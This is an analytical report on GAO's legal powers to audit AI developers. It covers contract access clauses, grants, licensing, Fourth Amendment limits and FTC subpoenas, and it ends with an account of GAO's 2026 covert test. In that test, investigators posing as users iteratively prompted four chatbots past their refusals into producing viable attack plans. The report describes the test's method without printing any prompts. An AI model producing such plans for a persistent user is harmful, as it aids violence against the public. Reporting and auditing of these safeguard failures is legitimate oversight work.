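The leading case on the meaning of "directly pertinent" is *Bowsher v. Merck* (1983), in which the U.S. Supreme Court decided which of a drug company's cost records GAO could examine.

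The dispute grew out of Congress's interest in drug prices. In 1971 Senator Gaylord Nelson suggested that GAO use its contract rights to examine drug companies' costs. GAO first tried a voluntary study, and Merck and five other companies cooperated with the first phase. Merck hesitated over the second phase because it feared GAO would not keep its cost data confidential. GAO initially agreed to keep companies and products anonymous, but Nelson and Senator Edward Kennedy wanted the data published. In August 1974 GAO sent formal demands to all six companies, and five went to court.

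GAO relied on four contracts that Merck had signed in 1973, three with the Defense Supply Agency and one with the Veterans' Administration. Each was for standard drugs at a fixed price set by Merck's catalog or by competition. The government had not negotiated the prices or asked for cost data. GAO wanted records of Merck's materials, labor, overhead and other corporate costs so it could judge whether the prices were reasonable.

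The justices looked at how Congress had written the access law in 1951. Representative Hardy's original bill covered "pertinent" records. Representative Hoffman objected that GAO could go "snooping" through any contractor's business and proposed adding "directly." Hardy accepted the change, and the House adopted it without debate.

Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, writing for a majority of five, treated the added word "directly" as a limit on which records GAO could demand. The government had argued that Merck's research and advertising records were directly pertinent because federal payments helped cover the cost of that work. O'Connor replied that this reasoning would give GAO access to almost all of a contractor's records, including those on products the government had never bought.

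The Court allowed GAO to see records of direct costs, such as raw materials, factory labor and quality control. It barred GAO from records of research and development, marketing, distribution and administration, except where Merck itself had allocated those costs to the contract. The government estimated that direct costs might be as little as 9 percent of a drug's price, so GAO could examine the costs behind only part of the price. The majority added that GAO could see records of indirect costs under a contract that reimbursed them, because the company would then be claiming that those costs were part of the government's work.

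Merck also argued that GAO was misusing its contract rights to study an industry for interested senators. The Court ruled that GAO could combine records it had lawfully obtained under separate contracts, even though senators had encouraged the study. An AI developer could not defeat a valid demand merely by showing that a committee wanted the information.

The other four justices agreed with parts of the decision but disagreed about how much GAO should see. Justice Byron White, joined by Thurgood Marshall, would have given GAO more access. White thought Congress wanted GAO to find out whether the government had paid a fair price, which is hard to do without seeing the largest costs. He would have let GAO see the records of any cost that it could prove was likely to have had a direct and substantial effect on the price. Courts could still refuse a demand that was unreasonable or too burdensome.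 The majority thought this test would lead to constant litigation and preferred a clear rule.

Justice Harry Blackmun, joined by John Paul Stevens, would have given GAO access to fewer records. He pointed out that the law covers records pertinent to the contract, and a contract is a bargain between two parties. Because Merck's costs had played no part in this bargain, he thought GAO should see only what it needed to verify the terms, for example, that Merck had a genuine catalog price and had delivered the right drugs. He added that research notes and formulas might be pertinent to a product without being pertinent to the contract for it.

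Blackmun's distinction would be a serious obstacle to an AI safety audit, because a developer could argue that its safety tests concern the model and not the sale. But only two justices adopted it. The majority let GAO see some records about the specific product the government had bought, including those on the cost of quality control. That helps GAO, although it could learn what a company spent on testing without learning the results. The case was about prices, so it does not settle whether GAO can see safety records.

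The decision prompted calls for a clearer law. Feldman argued in *The Comptroller General's Authority to Examine Contractor Books and Records* that Congress should reform GAO's access rights.

### The agreements AI developers hold

The Defense Department's 2025 agreements with Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI cover the development of AI for national security work (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). OpenAI's was an "other transaction" agreement for a prototype, and Anthropic described its own the same way.

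These two agreements are worth up to $200 million each, so they seem to easily exceed the $5 million threshold, although a company might dispute that if the department had committed to pay only a small part of the maximum. It is less certain whether an exception applies. If OpenAI had not signed any agreement in the previous year that gave a government body audit access, the department could lawfully have left the GAO clause out. Google has sold to the government for much longer, so it would be less likely to qualify for that exception if its agreement was also an other transaction.

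In August and September 2025 the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for the whole government, announced deals that let an agency get ChatGPT or Claude for $1, Gemini for 47 cents and Grok, xAI's model, for 42 cents. A single order at such a price is far below the simplified acquisition threshold, so by itself it would probably give GAO no right to the developer's records. If the agency ordered through a larger contract that exceeded the threshold, that contract's clause might apply. The prices were temporary, so an auditor would also need to find out what replaced them.

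On August 31, 2026, the Defense Department announced that Grok and ChatGPT had joined Gemini in its department-wide AI portal (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). In September, the department was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

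Losing that work would not immediately end GAO's access to Anthropic's records. If the agreement contained the usual clause, GAO could probably still request them in an audit that began in 2027, because its right to them lasts until three years after the final payment.

### Which records GAO could probably see

The table applies *Merck* to a developer that sells a model directly to an agency under a fixed-price contract that includes the standard commercial clause and exceeds the threshold. This application of the case is an interpretation and is not settled law.

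| Record | Can GAO see it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Invoices and usage bills | Yes | They record the transactions, and the agency should have copies |
| Incident logs for government use | Probably, if the developer keeps them | They show how the developer performed the contract |
| Safety tests of the model supplied | Doubtful, but GAO has a good argument | They concern the specific product, but *Merck* was about costs |
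| Security reviews | Doubtful | Some cover the systems that serve the agency, while others cover the whole company |
| Training costs | Mostly no | They resemble the research costs in *Merck* |
| Safety tests of unreleased models | No | The agency has not bought the model |
| Monitoring of the developer's own use of its models | No | It involves no transaction with the government |
| Board papers | Mostly no | They usually concern the whole company, though one about the contract itself might qualify |

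GAO's argument for access to a developer's safety tests is strongest when the contract sets a requirement that the tests measure. If a contract required minimal refusal rates, for example, the developer's measurements of refusals would be evidence of whether it had delivered what it promised. GAO could then ask how reducing refusals affected the model's willingness to help with dangerous tasks. If the contract had no requirements on safety or behavior, the developer could more easily argue that its tests were private research.

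A developer usually tests a model before release, when no agency has bought it. If an agency later receives that model, GAO has a stronger claim to the records of those tests, because they now concern a product the government bought. GAO might therefore learn that a developer had ignored a warning, but only after the model was in use.

**Training costs.** Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer spends $2 billion to train a model that earns $8 billion, including $80 million from one federal contract. Allocating the training cost by revenue would assign $20 million to the contract. Under *Merck*, GAO could probably examine the records behind that $20 million only if the developer had made the allocation itself. GAO would have a better claim to records of the computing cost of answering the agency's requests, which is more like a direct cost.

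A version that the developer adapts for the military is different because the adaptation is for a specific government product. White read the majority opinion as giving GAO access to records of research costs of this kind, but noted that the opinion was unclear on the point.

The rewritten commercial rules include a clause on basic protection of contractors' information systems. If the contract contains that clause, a security review of whether the developer complied with it should be directly pertinent to the contract. A review of how well the developer protects an unreleased model from theft probably would not be, unless the same systems also served the agency.

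An other transaction with the full GAO clause could change several of these answers. Because that clause omits the word "directly," GAO could plausibly ask for training costs, company-wide security reviews and even tests of unreleased models. A court might still read the clause as covering only records with some connection to the project. White also notes that the Fourth Amendment requires a subpoena for business records to be relevant, specific and limited in scope, so GAO would do better to ask for named test reports than for everything a developer has written about safety.

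### What a contract could add

An agency could avoid most of these arguments by writing safety records into the contract. The simplest way is to require the developer to deliver its test results and incident reports to the agency. They then become agency records, and GAO can see them without showing that they are directly pertinent. This works less well for records that the developer refuses to let out of its offices, such as details of its defenses against theft. For those, a contract could give GAO a right to inspect, with a clause such as this one:

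> The Contractor shall keep records of safety tests, incidents and security reviews for each model it supplies, and for any more capable model it develops during this agreement. The Comptroller General may examine these records and interview any employee about them until five years after final payment.

This draft would fill several gaps in the standard commercial clause by requiring the developer to keep the records, covering unreleased models and allowing interviews. Because the developer would have agreed to these terms, GAO could enforce its right to the records by subpoena. If the agency bought through a reseller, it would also need to require the reseller to get the developer's consent to the same terms.

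A Federal Register (2009) rule set a precedent for a broader right by adding special audit clauses for contracts that used money from that year's economic stimulus law. The version for negotiated contracts, which is still in the Federal Acquisition Regulation, leaves out the word "directly," gives inspectors general the same access as GAO and extends GAO's access to subcontractors. It also allows interviews with any officer or employee of the contractor. The clause still covers only records that pertain to the contract, so by itself it would not cover a model the government had not bought.

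An agency buying commercial AI would face two obstacles under the rewritten rules. It generally could not demand technical information about commercial software that the seller does not normally give the public, and its contracting officer could add a nonstandard clause only with a formal deviation or a rule in the agency's own supplement to the FAR. The agency could more easily negotiate such a clause in an other transaction agreement, which does not have to follow these rules.

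Developers could reasonably object to the burden. Of the six drug companies, only Hoffmann-La Roche complied with GAO's 1974 demand. According to Merck, GAO's auditors spent two years there and still had not finished when the company stopped cooperating. Developers would also worry about leaks of trade secrets or of details that could help an attacker. A contract could address some of these concerns by listing the records in advance, limiting the length of each visit and requiring auditors to read the most sensitive material on the developer's premises.

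Congress could require such a clause in every large federal AI contract. In *Merck*, the company did not dispute that Congress could make contractors open all their cost records as a condition of doing business with the government. A uniform rule would give agencies more bargaining power, because a developer that refused it would lose the whole federal market. But an agency that depended on one developer's model might still press for a waiver.

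A developer can also refuse to sell to the government or stop selling to it. If it stops, GAO's rights under the old contracts would expire, normally three years after the final payment, and would probably never cover models the developer trained after it stopped selling. If a developer had no federal agreements, GAO would need a right to its records from another source, such as a license or a special statute.

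## Access through grants, licenses and special statutes

GAO can still get information about a developer that has never sold anything to the government if the developer takes a federal grant, needs a federal license or is covered by a law written to give GAO access. GAO has used each of these routes with universities, laboratories or banks, sometimes directly and sometimes through a regulator's files. As of early December 2026, none of them gives GAO a general right to see how a frontier AI developer tests its models.

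### Grants, partnerships, loans and shares

The access rule for grants is broader than the standard contract clause. Under 2 CFR 200.337 (eCFR), the Comptroller General, inspectors general and the funding agency may see "any records of the recipient or subrecipient pertinent to the Federal award" and interview staff about the award. GAO lost much of its case against Merck because of the word "directly," which the grant rule omits. Organizations that spend less than $1 million a year in federal awards are exempt from the usual audit requirements but must still keep their records open to GAO (Code of Federal Regulations, *2 CFR Part 200 Subpart F*, 2026).

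If the Department of Energy gave a developer a grant to adapt a model for fusion research, GAO could ask for the project's test results and question its engineers. GAO would also have a fair claim to safety tests of the underlying model, because the project would depend on that model. It would have a weak claim to tests of an unrelated, unreleased model.

An agency can't easily widen this right, because the same rule forbids it to impose other access requirements on recipients. An agency would probably need a statute or other special authority to use a grant to gain access to all of a developer's unreleased models. If a recipient refuses access, the agency can withhold payment, end the award or start debarment. Those penalties matter most to organizations that depend on grants, but the government still never obtained the Wuhan notebooks.

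The rule also applies only to grants and cooperative agreements, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *2 CFR Part 200* (2026). Cooperative agreements resemble grants but involve the agency more closely in the work. The rule binds companies only where an agency's regulations or a program's statute allow it. The Department of Energy has extended its grant rules to companies, as the eCFR's *§ 910.122 Applicability* (2014) shows, but most of its known arrangements with AI developers are neither grants nor cooperative agreements.

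In December 2025 the Department of Energy announced memorandums of understanding with 24 organizations, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025) describes them as part of the Genesis Mission, a program to speed up science with AI. Such memorandums normally commit neither side to pay the other. The companies seem to provide most of the support. EnergyNow (2025) reported that Anthropic would supply Claude and a team of engineers, and OpenAI had already deployed its models in national laboratories. Both companies have also donated resources to the National AI Research Resource, a federal pilot that gives academic researchers computing power and models.

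A closer partnership with a national laboratory often uses a cooperative research and development agreement. Despite the similar name, this is not a "cooperative agreement" under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 200.1 Definitions*, so the grant rule doesn't apply. A company that runs its own work on a laboratory's supercomputer usually signs a user agreement, which is not a grant either. The department can also use "other transactions," but *2 CFR 930.340* (2025) gives GAO no new rights under them and refers only to whatever authority it has elsewhere. GAO could still learn something about a partnership from the laboratory's work records, which the department's contracts generally make government property.

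The 2005 law that authorizes the Department of Energy's loan guarantees for energy projects lets the Comptroller General see the borrower's records for an audit. In November 2025 the department announced a $1 billion loan to the power company Constellation to restart a Pennsylvania reactor, whose electricity Microsoft had agreed to buy. GAO could ask Constellation about the reactor, but the loan gives GAO no right to see Microsoft's tests of the AI models that the electricity helps run.

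The government might also become a part-owner of AI developers. President Trump said in June 2026 that it might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then suggested that leading AI companies each give the government a 5 percent stake, according to Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026). In early July, PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) reported that Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a stake.

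A 5 percent government stake would not make an AI developer a federal agency or a grant recipient. GAO could audit the office that managed the shares and read whatever the company sent that office as a shareholder. For anything more, the government would have to write GAO access into the agreement under which it took the shares. GAO could enforce that right by subpoena, because the company would have granted access "by agreement."

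### Inspection as a condition of holding a pathogen

The select agent rules give the government much stronger powers. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 73.18 Inspections* (2005) allows the HHS Secretary to inspect, without notice, any site where regulated work takes place and to copy any records relating to that work. The Secretary may also inspect the premises and records before granting a registration. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Inspection Checklist for Inspections* repeats both powers, so inspectors can record whether a laboratory complied. A private laboratory must accept these terms to work with the pathogens, even if it has never received federal money.

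These inspection powers belong to HHS and the Department of Agriculture, so GAO cannot use them to enter a laboratory. GAO can see the records that inspectors copy and the reports they write, because these become agency records. If an inspector reads a logbook without copying it, GAO has no general right to see it. GAO can also read the reports that laboratories must submit to the agencies, even when a laboratory declines to be interviewed, as two did during GAO's review of failed inactivation.

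GAO can then check the inspectors' work. It can see whether they issued reports by their own deadlines, look for violations they should have referred for a penalty, and ask the laboratories whether the visits covered the real dangers. GAO did much of this in its 2017 audit of the Federal Select Agent Program, without any power to enter the laboratories.

Congress could similarly require a license to train or release AI models above some level of capability, with inspection as a condition, and GAO could audit the licensing agency. The license would not cover developers whose models fall below that level, as the select agent rules do not cover a company that studies tuberculosis with its own money.

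### Does GAO need a regulator to audit?

This comparison suggests an argument that GAO can't do much about AI until Congress creates a regulator:

1. GAO may evaluate only a program or activity of the government.
2. GAO can compel a company to produce a record only if a law or an agreement already gives GAO access to it.
3. A regulator solves both problems, because its work is a government program and the records it collects from companies become agency records.
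4. No federal body licenses frontier AI developers or routinely inspects them.
5. GAO therefore can't audit how developers control the risks of their models.

The first premise is correct, but GAO could still examine a lack of oversight. It could ask agencies what they know about the models that American companies are training, just as it once asked them how many high-containment laboratories existed. The answers would show what the government does not know, which may be useful to Congress, but they would not show whether any particular developer was careful.

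The second premise is also correct, although a law can grant access without creating a regulator. The third depends on how well the regulator does its job. CDC's inspectors missed the infection at Texas A&M, for example, so GAO would have found nothing about it in the inspectors' report. The fourth holds as of early December 2026, but several agencies have other records about developers because they buy, test or investigate AI products.

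GAO needs a government activity to evaluate and a legal source of records. It can find some of both without a regulator, but it would lack a steady supply of comparable records on every leading AI developer.

The better argument for a regulator is that its rules would give GAO criteria for judging a developer's conduct, and it could act on GAO's recommendations. Even if Congress gave GAO access to all of OpenAI's files, OpenAI would not have to respond to GAO's recommendations. A regulator, as a federal agency, would have to respond in writing and might be able to order OpenAI to make the recommended changes.

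### Could inspectors enter an AI company without a warrant?

If Congress copied the select agent rules for AI companies, inspectors could arrive unannounced. But the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches, limits inspections of businesses as well as homes.

In 1975 a federal workplace-safety inspector asked to search the working areas of Barlow's, an electrical and plumbing company in Idaho. He had no warrant and no complaint about the company, and the owner turned him away. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that the owner could insist on a warrant. But it made the warrant easy to get, since the agency needs no evidence of a violation if it can show a judge that it chose the business under a neutral inspection plan.

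The Supreme Court makes an exception to the warrant requirement for closely regulated industries. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), it upheld a warrantless police search of a Brooklyn junkyard and set three conditions for such searches. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry, warrantless inspections must be necessary to the regulatory scheme, and the law must tell owners to expect inspections and limit the time, place and scope of those inspections.

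In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court kept the exception for closely regulated industries narrow. The city had required hotels to show their guest registers to the police on demand. The Court said it had treated only four industries as closely regulated: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and junkyards. Hotels needed licenses and had to follow many rules, but the Court did not think that running one posed a clear and significant risk to the public. It held that a hotel must have a chance to ask a neutral decision-maker to review the demand before facing a penalty for refusing.

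On this reasoning, AI development is not closely regulated today. Developers must follow the same general laws as almost every other company, such as those on consumer protection and employment, and no federal license puts them on notice to expect inspectors.

A comprehensive licensing law could change that. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), a case about mines, the Court said that a new and dangerous industry such as nuclear power should not escape inspection just because its regulation was recent. Congress could make a similar argument about models that might help someone make a pathogen or break into a computer network.

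The need for surprise would be harder to show. A junkyard can get rid of stolen parts in an afternoon, but if the law required a developer to preserve its test records, a few days' notice should do little harm. Surprise would be more useful for testing security, such as whether unauthorized staff can reach the computers that store an unreleased model. Even then, Congress could avoid much of the legal risk by having inspectors get a *Barlow's* warrant when a company refuses entry.

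The Supreme Court has not ruled on select agent inspections. The danger of the pathogens and the detail of the rules favor the government. But section 73.18 sets no limits on the hours or frequency of inspections, and a laboratory could cite that omission to challenge an inspection under *Burger*.

These cases would affect GAO less than they would affect a regulator, because GAO mostly asks for documents. If a company ignores a GAO subpoena, GAO has to go to court to enforce it, so the company can contest the demand before it faces any punishment.

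### When Congress sends GAO in directly

Congress has several times given GAO access through laws on particular subjects. GAO has had access to bank regulators' files since 1978, under section 714 of title 31. The 2008 bank rescue law and the CARES Act, the main pandemic relief law of 2020, also gave GAO special access rights.

| Law | Records it opened | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Bank supervision, 1978 | "all records and property of or used by" the bank regulators | GAO needs the regulator's written consent to examine an open bank on site |
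| Bank rescue, 2008 | Records "belonging to or in use by" the rescue program | As first enacted, it did not clearly cover the banks' own files |
| Pandemic relief, 2020 | Records of any "contractor, grantee, recipient, or subrecipient" about the aid | The records must concern federal pandemic efforts or assistance |

Section 714 is the closest model for auditing an AI regulator. It lets GAO take statistically meaningful samples of bank examination reports, along with the examiners' working papers and letters. GAO can then judge whether examiners noticed a bank's problems and acted on them, without examining the bank itself. GAO generally may not publicly identify an open bank or its customers, but the regulators can't use this restriction to withhold information from an authorized committee of Congress. The law also bars GAO from auditing certain Federal Reserve activities, including its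 decisions on monetary policy. An AI regulator might ask for a similar exclusion for national security work, and a broad one could prevent GAO from reviewing the most important tests.

The 2008 bank rescue gave the Treasury up to $700 billion to stabilize the financial system, and the Treasury used much of the money to buy shares in banks. The law required GAO to report at least every 60 days, and GAO could question the program's officers and outside advisers. In 2009 Congress extended GAO's access to include companies that took part in the program and barred GAO from publicly disclosing their trade secrets. If the government buys shares in AI developers, it should settle GAO's access before it pays, when the companies have most reason to agree.

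The CARES Act was broader. It expressly covered private entities that received assistance, and it let GAO interview their staff and inspect facilities involved in the work. GAO could enforce its access through section 716, but the statute's broad terms did not guarantee quick cooperation. In June 2020, GAO reported that the Small Business Administration had still not provided detailed data on loans from its main pandemic program for small businesses.

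In all three cases, GAO gained access through either public money or an existing regulator. A law directing GAO to audit AI companies with neither connection would be unusual but probably constitutional. The Congressional Research Service's *Walker v. Cheney* explains that Congress may compel private companies to provide information for its legislative work and may delegate that investigative power. It cites two appeals court rulings that upheld GAO's power to enforce access to records of McDonnell Douglas. Because McDonnell Douglas was a defense contractor, the rulings don't directly settle whether GAO could enforce access to the records of a developer with no federal ties.

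An AI statute could borrow the CARES Act's rights to interview staff and inspect facilities, and the bank rescue law's protection of trade secrets. Instead of relying on a link to federal aid, it would have to define the companies it covers. It should also explicitly cover unreleased models, because a developer could otherwise argue that the law applied only to products already on sale.

### The Federal Trade Commission's files

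The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can demand records from AI companies without a licensing requirement or a new law. It enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices that covers most companies, whether or not they receive federal money.

On October 14, 2026, the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a type of subpoena. Curi (2026) first reported the demands for Axios in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, and the agency confirmed them to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Each demand runs more than 50 pages and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to an Axios source cited in Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). The same source expected the FTC to send demands to other AI organizations and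 to compel top executives to testify. OpenAI told Stanciuc (2026), in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*, that it would "engage constructively" with the agency.

Because companies make public claims about safety, the FTC has a reason to ask for internal records that might contradict those claims. It has a weaker case for demanding records about risks that don't involve customers, such as those from a developer using an unreleased model in its own research.

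GAO could later audit how the FTC ran the investigation, which is plainly a government activity, and request the companies' documents from the agency's files. The FTC might refuse, because its law restricts who may see material companies hand over under these demands. GAO could reply that, under the U.S. Code's *Title 31—Money and Finance § 716*, a confidentiality law blocks a GAO lawsuit only if it specifically exempts the records from disclosure to the Comptroller General.

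The White House's power to block a GAO suit by certification also covers law enforcement records, and a certification would be easiest to justify while the investigation was open. GAO would have a better chance of getting the records after the investigation closed, but the companies could then ask for their documents back. GAO should therefore ask the FTC early on to keep copies.

### Walker v. Cheney

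GAO's right to agency records also depends on whether a court will enforce it. In January 2001, President Bush set up a group under Vice President Dick Cheney to develop a national energy policy. Representatives Henry Waxman and John Dingell, Democrats in the House minority, asked GAO to investigate after reading reports that the group was meeting privately with selected outsiders. GAO wanted to know who had attended the meetings, how the group had chosen them, and what the work had cost.

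Cheney refused. He argued that section 712 allowed GAO to examine only the group's costs, and that section 717 did not apply because a presidential order, not a statute, had created the group. GAO sent a formal demand in July 2001 and reported the refusal to Congress in August. It dropped its request for minutes and notes but still did not get the rest. In February 2002 it sued the executive branch for the first time.

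Judge John Bates dismissed the case in December 2002 without deciding whether GAO was entitled to the records. "No court has ever before granted what the comptroller general seeks," he wrote, according to CBS News' *Judge Cans GAO Lawsuit Against Veep*. Bates held that the Comptroller General had suffered no injury of his own and was acting as an agent of Congress. He found any harm to Congress too vague, partly because neither chamber nor any committee had requested or subpoenaed the information. A House committee document, *Flaws in the District Court Decision in GAO's Lawsuit*, objected that the head of the Environmental Protection Agency can sue to enforce environmental law despite also having only an "institutional" interest.

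GAO decided not to appeal, saying that an appeal would take years and that the ruling applied only to the unusual facts of the case. But the ruling weakened GAO's threat to sue, which had worked before. In 2000, GAO had sought records on how the government approved United Nations peacekeeping operations. The State Department negotiated access after a formal demand, and the Defense Department did so after GAO took the next step toward a lawsuit. The National Security Council continued to refuse, and the budget director blocked a suit by certification.

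Congress responded to the ruling 14 years later with the *GAO Access and Oversight Act of 2017*, which expressly authorized the Comptroller General to sue for agency records and required courts to recognize that authorization. This met Bates's objection that Congress had not clearly approved the suit. It may not meet his other objection, because the Constitution requires a plaintiff to have suffered an injury and Congress can't waive that requirement. The law also left in place the power to block suits by certification.

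The 2017 law also made clear that nothing in the Social Security Act limits GAO's access to records, including a national database of newly hired workers that HHS had refused to share. An AI law with strict secrecy rules could cause a similar dispute unless it mentioned GAO by name.

The Congressional Research Service thought *Walker* would probably not weaken GAO's access to private companies' records, because a suit against a company does not set Congress against the president. GAO might therefore find it easier to enforce a clear right to Anthropic's records than a right to the files of an agency that had inspected Anthropic. A law creating an AI regulator could give GAO both rights, so that an uncooperative agency could not block the audit.

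GAO would still need political support, because the Comptroller General decides whether to sue and may not want a long fight with the White House. Two members in the minority started the Cheney case, and Bates counted the lack of a committee request or subpoena against GAO. Anyone who expects an agency to resist an audit of its AI work should try to get a committee's backing before the audit begins. A committee can subpoena the records itself, and Congress can cut the budget of an agency that refuses.

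## GAO's 2026 covert test of four AI chatbots

GAO has already examined frontier AI products without any right to the companies' records. In spring 2026, its investigators posed as ordinary users and tried to get four popular chatbots to help them plan an attack. All four helped, according to GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (GAO-27-108814, 2026). GAO issued the report on October 16 and released it to the public on November 18.

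Senator Maggie Hassan, the ranking member of the Joint Economic Committee, requested the work, which makes it another example of the minority party using GAO. She wanted to know how people could misuse commercial AI in ways that threaten national security and harm the economy. Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's audits of information technology and cybersecurity, described the test as something of a departure from GAO's usual reviews of government functions, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). GAO needed no contract clause or subpoena, because anyone can open an account with these companies. GAO had told CDC about its 2008 perimeter checks at laboratories, but the AI developers did not know about this test.

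### How GAO ran the test

GAO chose two scenarios after talking to experts: a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. It then identified Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini as the four most-used platforms as of April 2026, based on usage statistics. It randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario and reported the results under the letters A to D, without saying which letter stood for which platform.

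According to *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), which draws on the full report, the investigators posed as people with little knowledge of AI, using individual accounts and invented identities. They first tried prewritten prompts from published sources, which failed on all four platforms, and then wrote their own in response to each platform's answers. Under GAO's stopping rule, a test ended when the platform produced potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours without any.

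Safeguards on all four platforms refused requests, removed information or suspended an account. GAO got past them using techniques it described as common, and each platform produced a usable plan in less than 12 hours. GAO did not publish its prompts or the most dangerous details.

To check the plans, GAO consulted experts, including a bomb squad commander, and visited some of the places involved. It did not build or attack anything and could not safely verify every step. By "viable," GAO meant that a person could probably carry out a plan made with the information, which is a weaker claim than that the attack would succeed. *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) reports that the site visits also revealed some factual errors about the places. An attacker who visited a site could probably notice such errors too.

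GAO classified the work as a performance audit, but its method was closer to a technical evaluation because the investigators did not examine how the companies managed the risk.

### No recommendations

GAO made no recommendations to federal agencies or to the companies. It had not reviewed any agency's work, and the law would not have required a company to respond. It could have suggested legislation to Congress, but only concluded that misuse of the technology was "a growing risk to national and economic security."

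GAO therefore has no recommendation to track in its public database, and any follow-up depends mainly on Congress. Hassan expects to chair the Senate Homeland Security Committee from January 2027 and has promised that one of her first hearings will cover AI risks.

### What the companies said

GAO interviewed officials from all four companies and printed the companies' written comments in the report. All four said they had improved their products since the test.

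Anthropic did not dispute that a determined tester can sometimes get harmful content out of an AI system. It said it took the finding seriously and designs its safeguards in layers because any single one can fail. It also said it could not verify GAO's findings, and it objected to comparing the models. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reported that GAO had shared its findings with the companies on request, so Anthropic may have wanted more detail than GAO gave it. Its objection to comparing the models is sound, since the platforms faced different scenarios and prompts. GAO's use of letters instead of company names at least prevented the public from ranking the companies.

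**Google** said that GAO had tested earlier models and that it was continuing to improve them.

OpenAI said it had reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses from the test and found that three fell short of its current policy expectations. Walsh told FedScoop that a company, probably also OpenAI, had sorted more than 300 of GAO's prompts and found that about a third received harmless answers, another third were refused, and the rest were redirected toward something less harmful. Walsh replied that the investigators still "got the nefarious information that we were after."

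OpenAI's figure and GAO's finding can both be correct, because OpenAI counted individual responses and GAO judged whole conversations. If three responses contained what an attacker needed, the other 322 would make little difference. But GAO and OpenAI may also disagree about which responses were dangerous, particularly where the facts were already public. Independent experts could help settle this by reading the full transcripts in confidence.

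**SpaceXAI**, the SpaceX division formerly called xAI, said it was working diligently to improve safety with each release. It added that the responses came from paid accounts in the United States, for which it has "unique moderation policies." GAO's result may therefore not apply to Grok's free or foreign accounts, though paying American customers are an ordinary group of users.

GAO said the companies' assurances did not change its conclusion. Walsh told reporters that the companies called misuse an area of concern and continuing research, but he said the technology "can be dangerous" in its current state. He also said the results were evidence that the products "are not fully in the control of the companies that are operating them." The test supports that statement in the narrow sense that each company's product did something the company had tried to prevent.

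### What one test per platform can prove

One success shows that a platform's safeguards could fail against a persistent user, but it provides very little evidence of how often they fail. GAO cautioned that its sample was not statistically significant, according to *GAO's Chatbots Produced Attack Plans* (2026), The Stochastic Parrot's AI-written comparison of the press coverage.

By the usual statistical standard, a success rate is ruled out only if the observed result would have had less than a 5 percent chance of occurring at that rate. One success in a single attempt against a platform therefore rules out only success rates below 5 percent for attempts as persistent as GAO's.

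The four results together are stronger evidence than any one alone. If *p* were the same for every platform and the tests were independent, the chance of four successes in four attempts would be *p*<sup>4</sup>. That is below 5 percent when *p* is less than about 47 percent, so the results suggest that such attempts succeed about half the time or more. But the assumptions are doubtful, because the platforms have different safeguards and GAO ran all four tests. The estimate also applies only to attempts that may take hours and hundreds of prompts, not to ordinary conversations.

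Random assignment kept GAO from choosing the easier scenario for a particular company. But with only one test per platform, GAO could not show whether a difference in results came from the platform, the scenario or luck. To separate these, it would have needed to run both scenarios several times on every platform, ideally with different investigators.

The stopping rule also limits the findings. GAO stopped once it had potentially feasible information, so it did not measure how much more a platform would have provided. GAO noted that the time needed could vary with the subject and the user's experience.

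### Would a search engine have done as well?

GAO acknowledged that the information was not new, but said the platforms combined it into viable plans within hours instead of weeks or months. This is plausible, but GAO did not have anyone attempt the same task with an ordinary search engine, so it did not measure the time saved.

GAO could have randomly given half of a group of volunteers a chatbot and the other half a search engine without AI features. It would have given both groups the same scenario and time limit, and experts would have graded the plans without knowing which tool each volunteer had used. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chatbot users needed 10 hours on average. If the search users needed 200 hours, the chatbot would greatly help an attacker, but if they needed only 14, better safeguards on chatbots would do little to slow an attacker down. GAO would also have had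 to protect the volunteers and their plans, which may be one reason it didn't attempt such an experiment.

Real cases show that attackers use AI, but not how much difference it makes. ABC News reported that, according to authorities, gunmen had used AI to plan mass shootings in Florida and Canada. It also reported that one AI company had disclosed that users in Yemen tried and failed to build missiles with its model's help. A person who gets instructions may still lack the materials, skill or time to follow them.

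### How quickly the results aged

GAO released the report publicly about seven months after the tests and about a month after finishing it. By then, as Brinsa points out, the companies had replaced the products GAO tested.

The newer products may be harder to misuse, since the companies may have strengthened their safeguards. They are not necessarily safer, though, because a more capable model can give better help to someone who gets past those safeguards.

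GAO could deal with this by repeating the test. The audit ran from December 2025 to October 2026, but each platform produced its plan in less than half a day. With the method already designed, GAO could test new models soon after their release and publish a short update. It would have to change the scenarios each time, since a company could otherwise fix only the weakness GAO had found and leave similar ones in place.

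### What GAO could not see from outside

The companies' reactions to the covert accounts show that outsiders can learn little about how companies handle incidents. One company suspended GAO's account after the testing ended. Two others deleted parts of the chat history the next day, and GAO could not tell whether these deletions were safeguards or errors. GAO might have learned this from the companies' logs, along with whether an employee had looked at the conversations, how long that took, and whether anyone had considered calling the police.

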